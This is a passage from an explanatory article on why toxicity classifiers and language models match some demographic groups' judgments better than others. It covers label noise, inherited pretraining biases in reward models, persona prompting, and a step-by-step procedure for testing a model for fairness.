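| Share of toxic labels that are right | 80% | 90% |
| Measured sensitivity | 42% | 47% |
| Measured specificity | 96.9% | 96.9% |

Women's labels are wrong for about 20 of the 900 harmless comments, and men's for about 9. This difference is enough to create a five-point gap in sensitivity, with no gap in specificity. Binns and colleagues found almost the same pattern for the women-trained classifiers, with a four-point gap in sensitivity and almost none in specificity. The inputs were chosen to illustrate this effect, so the resemblance shows only that noise could produce such a gap.

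The formula assumes that the classifier's errors and the label's errors are independent once the group's collective judgment is known. This is probably not quite true, because borderline comments are hard for both raters and classifiers to judge. In Alipour and colleagues' analysis of language models, the odds that a model matched a given rater's label were about 83% lower when raters' disagreement about a text was two standard deviations higher. If the classifier flagged 20% of the harmless comments wrongly labelled toxic, rather than 2%, the measured sensitivities would be about 46% and 49%. The gap would shrink from five points to about three, so the formula probably overstates how large a gap label noise can produce.

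### Why noise matters less in training

Classifiers trained on women's labels were slightly more sensitive than those trained on men's when tested on either group's labels. This does not contradict the explanation that women's labels are noisier. Training on noisier labels might be expected to worsen performance, but random errors affect training and testing differently.

During training, the weight of a word depends on all the comments that contain it. If "idiot" appears in 500 comments and some have the wrong label, the errors shrink its weight but leave it clearly positive. The classifier can therefore learn to rank comments well even when individual labels are unreliable. In testing, each prediction is compared with one label, so a wrong label makes a correct prediction count as a mistake. Adding test comments makes the measured sensitivity more precise, but in the example above it would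 settle at 42%, not at the true 52%.

Balayn and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. They trained logistic regressions on a version of the Wikipedia data in which comments the raters disagreed on were as common as comments they agreed on. The table gives the models' accuracy when each label was the raters' majority vote and when it was one person's rating.

| Training labels | Tested on majority votes | Tested on individual ratings |
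|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 76% | 70% |
| Individual ratings | 77% | 71% |

Training on individual ratings did not lower accuracy, but testing on them lowered it by six points. Balayn and colleagues see the drop as a bias towards majority opinion, since the models serve people with minority views less well. It could equally mean that one person's rating is an unreliable measure of anything beyond their reaction that day, and the accuracies alone can't show which explanation is right.

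Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, provide further evidence that training can work despite label errors. They replaced 95% of the human labels on about 925,000 news-site comments with labels from partly trained neural networks. A BERT model trained on the mixture, with no information about which labels came from people, had an AUC of about 94% on human labels. The best method, which finished training on the human labels alone, raised the AUC by only 0.6 points. But the networks' mistakes were systematic, so this is not a pure test of random noise.

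One of Binns and colleagues' results is hard to explain by noise alone. Their mixed test labels came from about nine people per comment, which gives an error variance of about 0.20σ², the lowest of the three kinds of test label. If noise alone explained the differences in sensitivity, every classifier should have been most sensitive on the mixed labels. The classifiers trained on mixed labels were, but those trained on women's labels were 1.4 points less sensitive on mixed labels than on men's labels.

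Unequal numbers of raters don't seem to explain the gap with BERT either. Excell and Al Moubayed appear to have treated each rating as a separate label, so every label came from one woman or one man, and there was still a gap. Women's slightly lower agreement might explain part of it, but women and men may also differ in how bad a comment must be before they call it toxic.

### Where each group draws the line

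If one group calls more comments toxic, the additional ones are probably milder and harder to detect. Suppose women call 160 of 1,000 comments toxic, and men call 120 of those 160 toxic and no others. A classifier detects half of the 120 and a quarter of the 40 that only women call toxic. Its sensitivity is 50% for men and 70/160, or about 44%, for women. This gap arises even though the labels contain no errors and the classifier favors men's labels only because it detects severe comments more easily.

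The direction of this effect depends on which group is stricter, and this explanation works only if women were. If women were more lenient, their toxic labels would cover only the worst comments, and the classifiers should have been more sensitive for women. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) counted labels instead of averaging scores. Among comments that both groups had rated, 16.4% of women's labels and 12.1% of men's were toxic, so women were stricter. Binns and colleagues concluded the opposite, probably because they read the toxicity scale backwards. Balayn and colleagues also list −2 as "very toxic".

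Noise could explain some of the difference in counts. In the earlier example, random errors gave women 100 toxic labels and men 89, although the two groups' collective judgments were identical. But random errors should not change the average score, which was also lower for women.

The explanation also implies that specificity should be lower for men, because when the classifier flags the milder comments that only women consider toxic, the test against men's labels counts them as false positives. If the classifier in the example also flags 15 comments that neither group considers toxic, its specificity is 98.2% for women and 97.2% for men. In Binns and colleagues' experiment, however, specificity was 0.1 to 0.3 points higher for men. The explanation could still hold if the classifiers almost never flagged the comments that only women found toxic. It would then be close to the explanation about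 word counts, because those comments would contain little that the classifiers could recognise.

Like the raters, the classifier has a cut-off for calling a comment toxic, and one that suits men's labels could lower sensitivity for women. The gaps Agis Lerner and colleagues found remained even with the best cut-off for each test group. However, changing the classifier's cut-off does not change the raters' cut-off, so if a group's labels include more borderline cases, the classifier could still find them harder to match.

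### Agreement and accuracy in other comparisons

If unreliable labels usually caused such gaps, classifiers should generally match one group better when its members agree more with each other. The table shows which group agreed more and which group the classifiers matched better in studies by Binns and colleagues on toxicity, Al Kuwatly and colleagues on personal attacks, and Agis Lerner and colleagues on whether a moderator could fairly delete only one of two similar comments.

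| Task and groups | Group that agreed more | Group that classifiers matched better |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: women, men | Men | Men |
| Personal attacks: women, men | Men | Women, slightly |
| Personal attacks: native, non-native English speakers | Non-native speakers | Non-native speakers, in two of three cases |
| Personal attacks: under 30, over 30 | Over 30 | Neither consistently |
| Personal attacks: up to high school, further education | Up to high school, slightly | Up to high school |
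| Fair deletion: women, men | Men | Women |
| Fair deletion: non-White, White | Non-White | White |
| Fair deletion: under 38, 38 or over | 38 or over | 38 or over |
| Fair deletion: Democrats, independents, Republicans | Democrats, slightly | Independents |

In about half of the comparisons, the classifiers better matched the group whose raters agreed more. The second row is the most relevant because Al Kuwatly and colleagues used six women and six men per comment. Alpha was 0.45 for women and 0.51 for men, a wider difference than in the toxicity data, yet the classifiers did no worse on women's labels. This suggests that lower agreement alone does not create a large gap, and it is compatible with the unequal number of raters having caused the gap in the toxicity data.

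The comparison is rough because Al Kuwatly and colleagues report F1 scores, which tend to be higher when positive labels are more common. In the full set of personal-attack ratings, Liu and colleagues found that 18.7% of women's labels and 16.0% of men's were positive. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%, that difference alone would raise the F1 score for women by about one point, which could hide a small disadvantage for them.

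Agis Lerner and colleagues' measure of disagreement is also hard to compare across groups. It is roughly the chance that two random ratings of the same pair of comments differ, and it was 0.17 for women and 0.13 for men. A pair with only one rating from a group scores zero, so groups with fewer raters can look more united than they are. That may be why non-White raters, about a third of the total, had a score of only 0.11. Agis Lerner and colleagues know of no conclusive explanation in the literature for such differences between groups.

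### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The easiest experiment would use the existing Wikipedia ratings to test the women-trained classifiers against labels based on three women and three men per comment, leaving out the other men. This would raise the error variance of men's labels from 0.25σ² to 0.40σ². If sensitivity on men's labels then fell from about 47% to about 43%, the number of raters would explain most of the original gap. If it stayed at 47%, noise from small numbers of raters would be a poor explanation. Repeating the test with one, two, four and five raters would show whether the gap shrinks towards zero as labels become more reliable.

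A noise-corrected score would estimate sensitivity against the group's collective judgment instead of the recorded labels. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

true sensitivity = (measured sensitivity − (1 − q) · f) / q

With the invented figures, this gives 0.52 for both groups. To estimate q, researchers could ask perhaps 50 women and 50 men to rate a sample of the test comments, then check how often the original labels agree with these larger panels. The correction still assumes independent errors, but researchers could also use the panels to check whether the classifier and the original raters made mistakes on the same comments.

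A cheaper option is to estimate the errors from the existing ratings. Liu and colleagues' statistical model estimates each group's sensitivity and specificity as raters, along with each comment's true label. It assumes that raters make independent errors once the true label is known, and that a single truth holds for everyone. The model could therefore count a judgment that most women share and most men reject as women's error. Their preliminary analysis has the same problem because it found significant gender differences by comparing raters with the majority vote, and most of the raters were men. To answer the question about Binns and colleagues' result, researchers would need to fit such a model separately to women's and men's ratings.

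Researchers could test the word-count explanation by training logistic regression and a language model on the same comments and women's labels, then comparing their AUC on each group's test labels. AUC does not depend on the classifier's cut-off. The gap should be smaller for the language model if the limits of word counts cause it, but a better model should not remove a gap caused by noise in the test labels. BERT's gap was no smaller than that of the word-count classifiers, but Excell and Al Moubayed used it on an easier task, so the figures are not directly comparable.

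Balayn and colleagues gave their logistic regression each rater's age, gender and education, but its overall accuracy did not improve. Logistic regression adds the weight for gender to the weights for the words. Without extra features that combine the two, it can learn that women are stricter in general but not that they react differently to particular words.

Researchers could use simulated labels to measure how large a gap the procedure itself can create. They could generate both groups' ratings from the same rule, with realistic errors, and have three simulated women and six simulated men rate each comment. If the usual training and testing produced a four-point gap, a gap of that size could arise without any difference in opinion between the groups or any preference in the learner. A second simulation could make women's judgments depend partly on context, while keeping both groups' labels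 equally reliable, to measure how much of the gap inductive bias can produce.

Nanda and colleagues' method could supply the errors for a simulation. They trained nine networks on human labels and had the networks label comments they had not seen in training. Like people, such networks make more mistakes on difficult comments, so their errors are more realistic than labels flipped at random. But the networks also have inductive biases, and the patterns in their labels may be unusually easy for a similar network to learn. A simulation that used these labels could make a richer model look fairer than it would be with human raters.

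None of these experiments settles how much of the disagreement among women is noise. Some of it may come from stable differences between groups of women. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of the toxicity data, age had a much larger effect than gender on how raters compared with the majority. Asking the same people to rate the same comments again a few weeks later would help separate the two. If women often change their ratings, much of the variation is random, and averaging more ratings will reduce it. If they mostly repeat their ratings but disagree with each other, a larger panel would make the average more reliable, but a classifier that matched that average perfectly would still contradict many of the women it was meant to represent.

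## Language models and the preferences they bring from pretraining

When several solutions fit the training data, which one a network with random starting weights tends to learn depends only on its design and training procedure. Language models usually start a new task with weights from pretraining on huge amounts of text, and those weights already favour some answers over others. The pretrained weights act as an inductive bias because the model tends to settle on a solution close to them.

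### Why the starting point matters

The earlier model with two weights shows how a starting point can survive training. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer 2. Suppose pretraining has left the weights at (3, 1). The example changes both weights by the same amount, so gradient descent ends at (2, 0), which fits the example perfectly and keeps the original difference between the weights. A thousand copies of the example would not change this, but adding one example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the answer 1 would bring both weights to 1. More training data can remove an inherited preference, but only if some of the data are relevant to that preference.

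Pretraining also makes it harder to separate the effects of the data from those of the learner. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, meaning trains it further, on comments that are balanced in every respect, and the model still works better for one group. That preference may come from the pretraining text, though someone who looked only at the fine-tuning would attribute it to the learner. The model's inductive bias during fine-tuning comes largely from the pretraining data, which balancing the fine-tuning data does not change.

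### Love and freedom

The most detailed evidence that such preferences last comes from reward models, which are usually language models that developers have trained further on human preferences to score the outputs of other models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Six were built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma.

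The method builds on a search that some of the same researchers introduced in 2025. They gave a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as the answer. One Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

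In the 2026 study, the researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models ranked 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. The words relate to either agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), or communion, which concerns relationships ("friends", "love"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized effect.

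The preference was relative, since communion words also scored highly in Llama-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, these models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

The same difference appeared in the underlying language models. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to 82 of the nouns. They found the difference both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those that had only been pretrained.

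### The difference between two models as a reward

Reward models matter because developers use them to train other language models. In the standard method, training aims for a high average reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result is

π_new(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model is four times as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love" and the reward is the same for both, the new model is also four times as likely to answer "Freedom".

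Rearranging the formula gives an implicit reward for any two models, the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

r₁→₂(x, y) = c(x) + β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

where c(x) is the same for every answer. Suppose model 1 answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 10%, while model 2 answers "Love" 20% of the time and "Freedom" 50%. With β = 1, the implicit reward is 1.6 for "Freedom" and −1.1 for "Love", apart from the constant. Choosing model 2 as the starting point instead of model 1 has the same effect as adding this implicit reward to whatever reward the developers train with.

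The raw formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would produce. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under model 1 and one in a billion under model 2 would get a reward of 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. To check this score, they trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and those words scored highest.

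In a comparison of small Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between the two families, which covered Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The formula can describe the difference between almost any two models, so it does not by itself prove anything about values. But the rankings of these two words are striking because nothing in the calculation singled them out.

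### Training both models on the same preferences

Differences between published reward models could come from how their developers trained them. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and data. Each example was a pair of responses, one of which people had preferred. In one run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed during the first third of training, as the Gemma-based model moved towards words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one towards words such as "families". The remaining gap then stayed roughly constant.

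The difference shrank as the amount of data increased from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and it had mostly disappeared at about 100,000. Results were similar whichever of two collections the pairs came from.

That threshold does not hold for every model. A reward model that the researchers built from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and training on 106,000 pairs did not close its gap with the Llama-based model. Another team's published Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

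This is strong evidence that the choice of starting model can outweigh a large amount of identical training data. It is less clear what in pretraining causes the difference, because Llama and Gemma also differ in size, design and vocabulary. The tests also mainly used one-word answers.

The experiment concerns values and does not show whether a Gemma-based model would match women's or men's toxicity ratings more closely. People who write letters of recommendation tend to describe women in more communal terms, but this isn't evidence of how women rate comments. It would be stereotyping to infer from it that a model favoring communion words rates comments as women do.

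### Whose judgments language models match by default

Researchers have measured agreement with groups directly by asking language models to rate texts that people of known gender, race, age and education have also rated. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five points of a scale with the spread of each group's ratings:

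similarity = 1 − (average distance between the distributions, in steps) / 4

The distance is the smallest total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. For one comment, two of four men chose the second point and two chose the third. Of four women, two chose the first point, one the third and one the fifth. The two groups' averages are identical, but the similarity between their distributions is only 0.75.

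All the pretrained-only models and most of the instruction-tuned models matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian raters. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for the pretrained-only models and 0.047 for the instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 corresponds to moving about 36% of the probability by one step. Across the three tasks combined, every model was also closest to raters with a college degree. The average gap for gender was below 0.01.

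Part of the racial gap arises because some groups had few raters, which makes their labels less reliable. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the number of raters across groups, the gaps shrank, but the groups stayed in the same order for the instruction-tuned models and most of the others.

Earlier studies agree about race, but they are not independent. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o's and Claude's offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black raters' than from White raters' on a five-point scale, with no significant effect of gender. The paper calls the differences small and concludes that neither model has one clear default persona. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that nine models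 were closer to White raters on both offensiveness and politeness. Only one of the nine showed a gender gap on offensiveness, while most were slightly closer to women on politeness. All three studies drew their offensiveness and politeness ratings from the same collection, POPQUORN. After filtering, Occhipinti and colleagues' offensiveness data came from just 251 people, so a few unusual raters could influence all the results.

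The broader comparison by Alipour and colleagues, which used five datasets, makes that explanation for the racial gap less likely. After they allowed for other differences between the texts and between the raters, the odds that a model gave exactly the same label as a rater were still 11% lower for Black raters than for White ones. The models' ratings correlated better with women's than with men's in most of the datasets, but the odds of an exact match were about 4% lower for women. Alipour and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4's judgments of hate speech were closest to those of Asian Americans, and another that found no clear demographic pattern in its judgments of whether conversations were safe.

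These results give little support to the idea that pretraining makes language models judge as men do. Pretraining also can't explain the original toxic-comment result, because those classifiers were logistic regressions that had no pretraining. It could still have contributed to the gap with BERT.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared how seven reward models scored the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys with how 60 groups answered them. The models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. These models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, whereas the models that rated texts were closest to college graduates.

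Elle suggests that the shared ranking deserves more attention than the overall level of agreement, which depended mostly on the model. However, the correlation between models was 0.91 across income groups but only 0.3 across ethnic groups. The method also turns rewards into probabilities, so a reward model that barely distinguishes between answers will produce a nearly flat distribution. It could then seem close to any group whose members are divided, without sharing their opinions. The study did not trace the pattern to pretraining.

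### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Many researchers try to correct a model's default by describing a person in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer as a Black woman. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), which reviewed the prompts in 47 papers, calls this sociodemographic persona prompting. The prompts varied mainly in how they assigned the role and in the words they used to indicate the person's background.

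Occhipinti and colleagues found that personas improved the match with human raters for 10 of 11 pretrained models but only 5 of 12 instruction-tuned ones. Telling the instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person reduced their similarity to Black raters by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Telling them to answer as a woman reduced their similarity to women raters on offensiveness by 0.035. White and male personas helped slightly on average.

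The next table suggests why. Ratings run from 0 to 1. The "real" columns show how far each group's average is from the average of all raters, and the other columns show how far the persona moved the model's rating.

| Persona | Offensiveness, real | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Politeness, real | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
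| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.022 | +0.003 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.027 | +0.020 |
| Woman | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.029 | +0.009 |

Women and men rated offensiveness almost identically, but the instruction-tuned models gave ratings as if women were more easily offended. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a persona evokes a stereotype of the group. They also point out that much of the apparent benefit of personas comes from a general shift of the ratings in one direction. For example, the pretrained models overestimated offensiveness, and most personas lowered their ratings.

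Subtracting one persona's shift from another's removes the part they share. On offensiveness, Black raters' average was 0.070 above White raters'. The personas produced a difference of 0.075 in the pretrained models, close to the human gap, and 0.106 in the instruction-tuned ones. But on politeness, both kinds of model got the direction wrong. Black raters found the emails more polite than White raters did, while the Black persona raised the models' ratings less than the White persona did. Pretraining seems to supply some usable information about groups, but not reliably across tasks.

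Adding more detail to the persona does not solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) prompted five open models with personas built from every combination of the raters' recorded attributes. On toxicity, four of the models did best with one to three attributes. Mistral gained most, and its agreement with human ratings rose from 0.276 to 0.323 (weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Four of the five models did best with no persona on politeness, and three did on offensiveness. Adding race lowered Llama's agreement on politeness from 0.349 to 0.252.

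The gains on toxicity are probably somewhat overstated. Eight attributes allow 255 combinations, and the best of so many is likely to beat a single prompt without a persona partly by chance. The losses on politeness are harder to dismiss, because even the best combination usually failed to beat the prompt without a persona.

As a control, Schäfer and colleagues gave models irrelevant details, such as a star sign and a house number, and these sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic details did. The changes caused by particular irrelevant details did not follow a pattern, but some of those caused by demographic details did. A persona can therefore change a model's answers without conveying anything about the group.

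*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found that personas often fail for the groups they are meant to represent. It proposes using people's ratings to correct a model's estimate of each group's average. This is more defensible than relying on the persona alone, but it can mean asking members of under-represented groups to do more of the rating.

### Fine-tuning on a group's judgments

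Training on people's actual ratings gives a model evidence that a persona does not. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with a separate version for each group.

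The versions trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on average. This fits the ratings, since men had judged the same responses 18% less toxic than women had. Women agreed with each other as much as men did (alpha was 0.38 for both groups), so a difference in reliability is an unlikely cause. Scores for emotional awareness were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

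The models' toxicity differed slightly depending on which group's ratings they learned from. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's. Using the majority vote instead of every rating reduced that improvement to 0.158, so how the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than the raters' gender.

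Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score the text their models wrote, so GPT-4o mini's own default also influenced the results. The experiment shows that a group's ratings can change what a model writes, but it didn't test whether the version trained on women's ratings agreed with women more than with men. That comparison produced the surprise in the toxic-comment experiment.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested predictions against people's own ratings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five datasets with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, and gave the model each rater's gender, age, race and education. For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, these details improved predictions of how they would judge new texts. Giving the model an identification number for each rater improved predictions much more, and adding the demographic details to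 the number brought almost no further improvement.

For people whose ratings the model had never seen, demographic details gave almost no advantage over the text alone. The earlier improvement had come mainly from raters with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them and learn their individual habits rather than how their groups judge. The groups' average ratings may still differ, and the test of individual predictions does not rule out that a model could learn those averages. But it gives little reason to expect that knowing a new rater's gender or race will help a model much in predicting how that person will judge a comment.

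## Testing a model for fairness when its data are balanced

A count of the training data shows whether the groups are equal in number, in their share of positive labels, or in some other respect that the dataset records. It can also reveal that a group is missing. But it can't show how much the model learned from each example, which rule it learned, or whether the test labels are equally reliable for both groups. Developers have to test the trained model to find out.

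The procedure below has six steps. In an invented example, a news site uses a logistic regression on word counts to flag toxic comments, and its staff suspect that the classifier works better for readers under 40 than for older readers.

### Step 1: State the groups and the kind of balance

The groups here are defined by who labelled the data, because the question is whose judgments the classifier matches. The training data contain 50,000 comments, and three younger and three older readers rated each one. Each group's label is the majority vote of its three raters. The data are therefore balanced in the number of labellers and labels, but may not be balanced in the share of toxic labels or in how many comments mention younger and older people.

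The staff also choose their measure, sensitivity, before they see any results. Otherwise they could pick whichever measure gives the answer they want.

### Step 2: Report errors by group, with uncertainty

The test set has another 10,000 comments, rated the same way. Each group labels 2,000 of them toxic, though not the same 2,000. The classifier flags 1,700 comments, including 70% of those that younger readers call toxic and 60% of those that older readers call toxic.

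If the two sets of toxic comments were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap would run from 7 to 13 points. With only 100 toxic comments per group, it would run from −3 to 23 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Because the sets overlap, a better method is the bootstrap, which redraws the test comments at random thousands of times and recalculates the gap each time.

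### Step 3: Compare training groups and test groups

When the labels are judgments, the staff train three classifiers, one on each group's labels and one on both groups' labels. They then test all three against each group's labels. A classifier that flags more comments will usually have a higher sensitivity on either group's labels, so the staff set each classifier's cut-off to flag 1,700 comments.

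| Training labels | Younger readers' test labels | Older readers' test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Younger readers' | 71% | 60% |
| Older readers' | 69% | 61% |
| Both | 70% | 60% |

Each row compares how well one classifier matches different judges, and the scores within a row differ by 8 to 11 points. Each column keeps the judges the same and changes the training labels, and the scores within a column differ by only 1 or 2 points, much as in Binns and colleagues' results. Changing the mix of training raters would therefore achieve little. If each classifier had instead best matched the group that labeled its training data, the groups would probably be applying different rules that a classifier could learn.

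### Step 4: Estimate the best possible score for each group

A perfect model, one that always predicted a group's collective judgment, would still disagree with some of the group's test labels, because three raters can misrepresent the group. To estimate how often, the site asks 30 more younger readers to rate 1,000 of the comments that the younger group labelled toxic, and 30 more older readers to rate 1,000 that the older group labelled toxic. The panels confirm 90% of the younger group's toxic labels and 84% of the older group's, which are the highest sensitivities we could expect from a perfect model.

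Correcting the classifier's scores for these label errors gives a sensitivity of about 78% for younger readers and 71% for older ones. Unreliable labels therefore explain about 3 points of the 10-point gap. The panels add their own uncertainty, and the interval for the remaining gap is roughly 3 to 11 points.

A model can correlate more strongly with one rater's scores than two raters' scores correlate with each other, so agreement between individual raters is not the right ceiling. Suppose each rating is the group's average plus independent error, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.49. A model that predicted the average exactly would correlate with one rater's scores at √0.49, or 0.70. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites a 2022 simulation study by Richie, Grover and Tsui whose title makes the same point.

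Disagreement among raters is not always error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence from another language task that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings.

The source of the test labels can also affect the result of a fairness test. *False Confidence* (2026) studied models that outline structures in MRI scans of the neck. Some of the reference labels came from experts and others from a model trained on the experts' labels. When new models were trained on the same expert labels, their outlines were closer to the automated labels than to the experts' own. Testing against the automated labels overstated performance by about 8 points and could reverse the conclusion about whether a model was fair. A news site that used a language model to label its test comments would run a similar risk.

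### Step 5: Compare separate and joint training

The table from step 3 already contains this comparison. The separately trained classifiers score 71% on younger readers' labels and 61% on older readers', a gap of 10 points. The joint classifier's gap is also 10 points, so the amplification factor is 1 and joint training has not widened the gap.

When the groups are the people the data describe, developers need to train a separate model for each group to make the comparison, and each model has fewer examples to learn from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found in preliminary tests that separate classifiers made more errors for both groups because they had less training data. Developers can check the effect of training set size by also training a joint model on a random half of the data.

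### Step 6: Change the model and the random seed

Finally, the staff keep the data fixed and fine-tune a pretrained language model on both groups' labels. They do this ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. When the model flags the same number of comments, its average sensitivity is 76% for younger readers and 71% for older ones. The gap ranges from 3 to 7 points across the seeds. After the staff correct for label errors, sensitivity is about 84% for both groups.

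The corrected gap therefore came from the word-count classifier, which could not use the context that older readers' judgments depended on, so the remedy is to replace the classifier. The remaining measured gap of 5 points is what the unreliable labels would produce on their own, and having more older raters label each test comment would reduce it. The experiment does not show whether the language model did better because of its design or its pretraining.

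### Which part of a gap more data can close

Chen and colleagues show how to separate the causes of a gap that remains after such tests. They imagine drawing many training sets and training a model on each. The main prediction for a person is the one that most of these models make. The optimal prediction is the best one possible from the recorded features.

| Part of the error | Meaning | What reduces it |
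|---|---|---|
| Noise | The optimal prediction is wrong | New features or better measurements |
| Bias | The main prediction differs from the optimal one | A more suitable model |
| Variance | A single model differs from the main prediction | More training examples |

A group's error rate is the sum of the three parts, with an adjustment for cases where two mistakes cancel out. The gap between groups A and B is therefore

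gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

where N is noise, B is bias and V is variance. "Bias" here means the part of the error that comes from a learner whose preferences don't suit the data. When the labels are judgments, noise includes disagreement among raters, as *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) makes explicit.

Differences in noise, bias and variance can have opposite signs and cancel out, so a model can have no gap even when noise and bias both differ between groups. Suppose noise, bias and variance are 10, 2 and 3 points for A and 4, 8 and 3 points for B, so both groups have an error rate of 15%. A more flexible model that removed all the bias would lower the rates to 13% for A and 7% for B, which is better for both groups but creates a gap of 6 points. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have a gap of zero on average unless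 it gets more information or makes extra errors of its own.

More examples mainly reduce variance. To estimate how much, Chen and colleagues trained models on samples of different sizes and fitted a simpler form of Rolf and colleagues' scaling formula to each group's errors:

error_g(n) = α_g · n^(−β_g) + δ_g

Here n is the number of training examples, and the floor δ_g consists of noise and whatever bias would remain with unlimited data. For the Adult income data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners by 40%. The full dataset gave gaps of 6 points in missed high earners and 8 points in false positives. The curves suggested that with unlimited data these gaps would be about 4 and 8 points, so adding more people of the same kind would barely affect the gap in false positives.

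Noise is harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues estimated it at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women using one method. Another method gave upper limits of 4% for men and 2.7% for women. Men's incomes were harder to predict by both methods, but the results differ too much for either to be a reliable estimate of the best possible accuracy.

Finding the people for whom a gap is widest can suggest which features to add. Among managers and executives, the classifier missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, compared with 54% of such women and 46% of such men in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories. In intensive care records, error rates for predicting death among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which gives a far more specific target for data collection than the overall gap does.

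The news site's staff can retrain the word-count classifier on 12,500 and 25,000 comments. If the gap stays near 10 points, variance is not the main cause. The table lists this test with the six steps.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gap changes direction between seeds or test samples | Chance | More test cases and more training runs |
| The gap matches the difference between the groups' best possible scores | Unreliable test labels | More raters per test case |
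| Each classifier best matches the group that labelled its training data | Different standards of judgment | A decision about whose judgments to follow |
| The gap is wider under joint training | Conflicting patterns, or a preference for the simpler one | Group membership as a feature, or more weight on the harder group |
| The gap changes with the type of model | Inductive bias | A different model or different features |
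| The gap shrinks as the training set grows | Variance | More examples from the worse-served group |
| The gap persists with every model and amount of data | Missing information | New features or better measurements |

These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it, because several causes can operate at once and two types of model may share the tendency that creates the gap.

### How much random seeds matter

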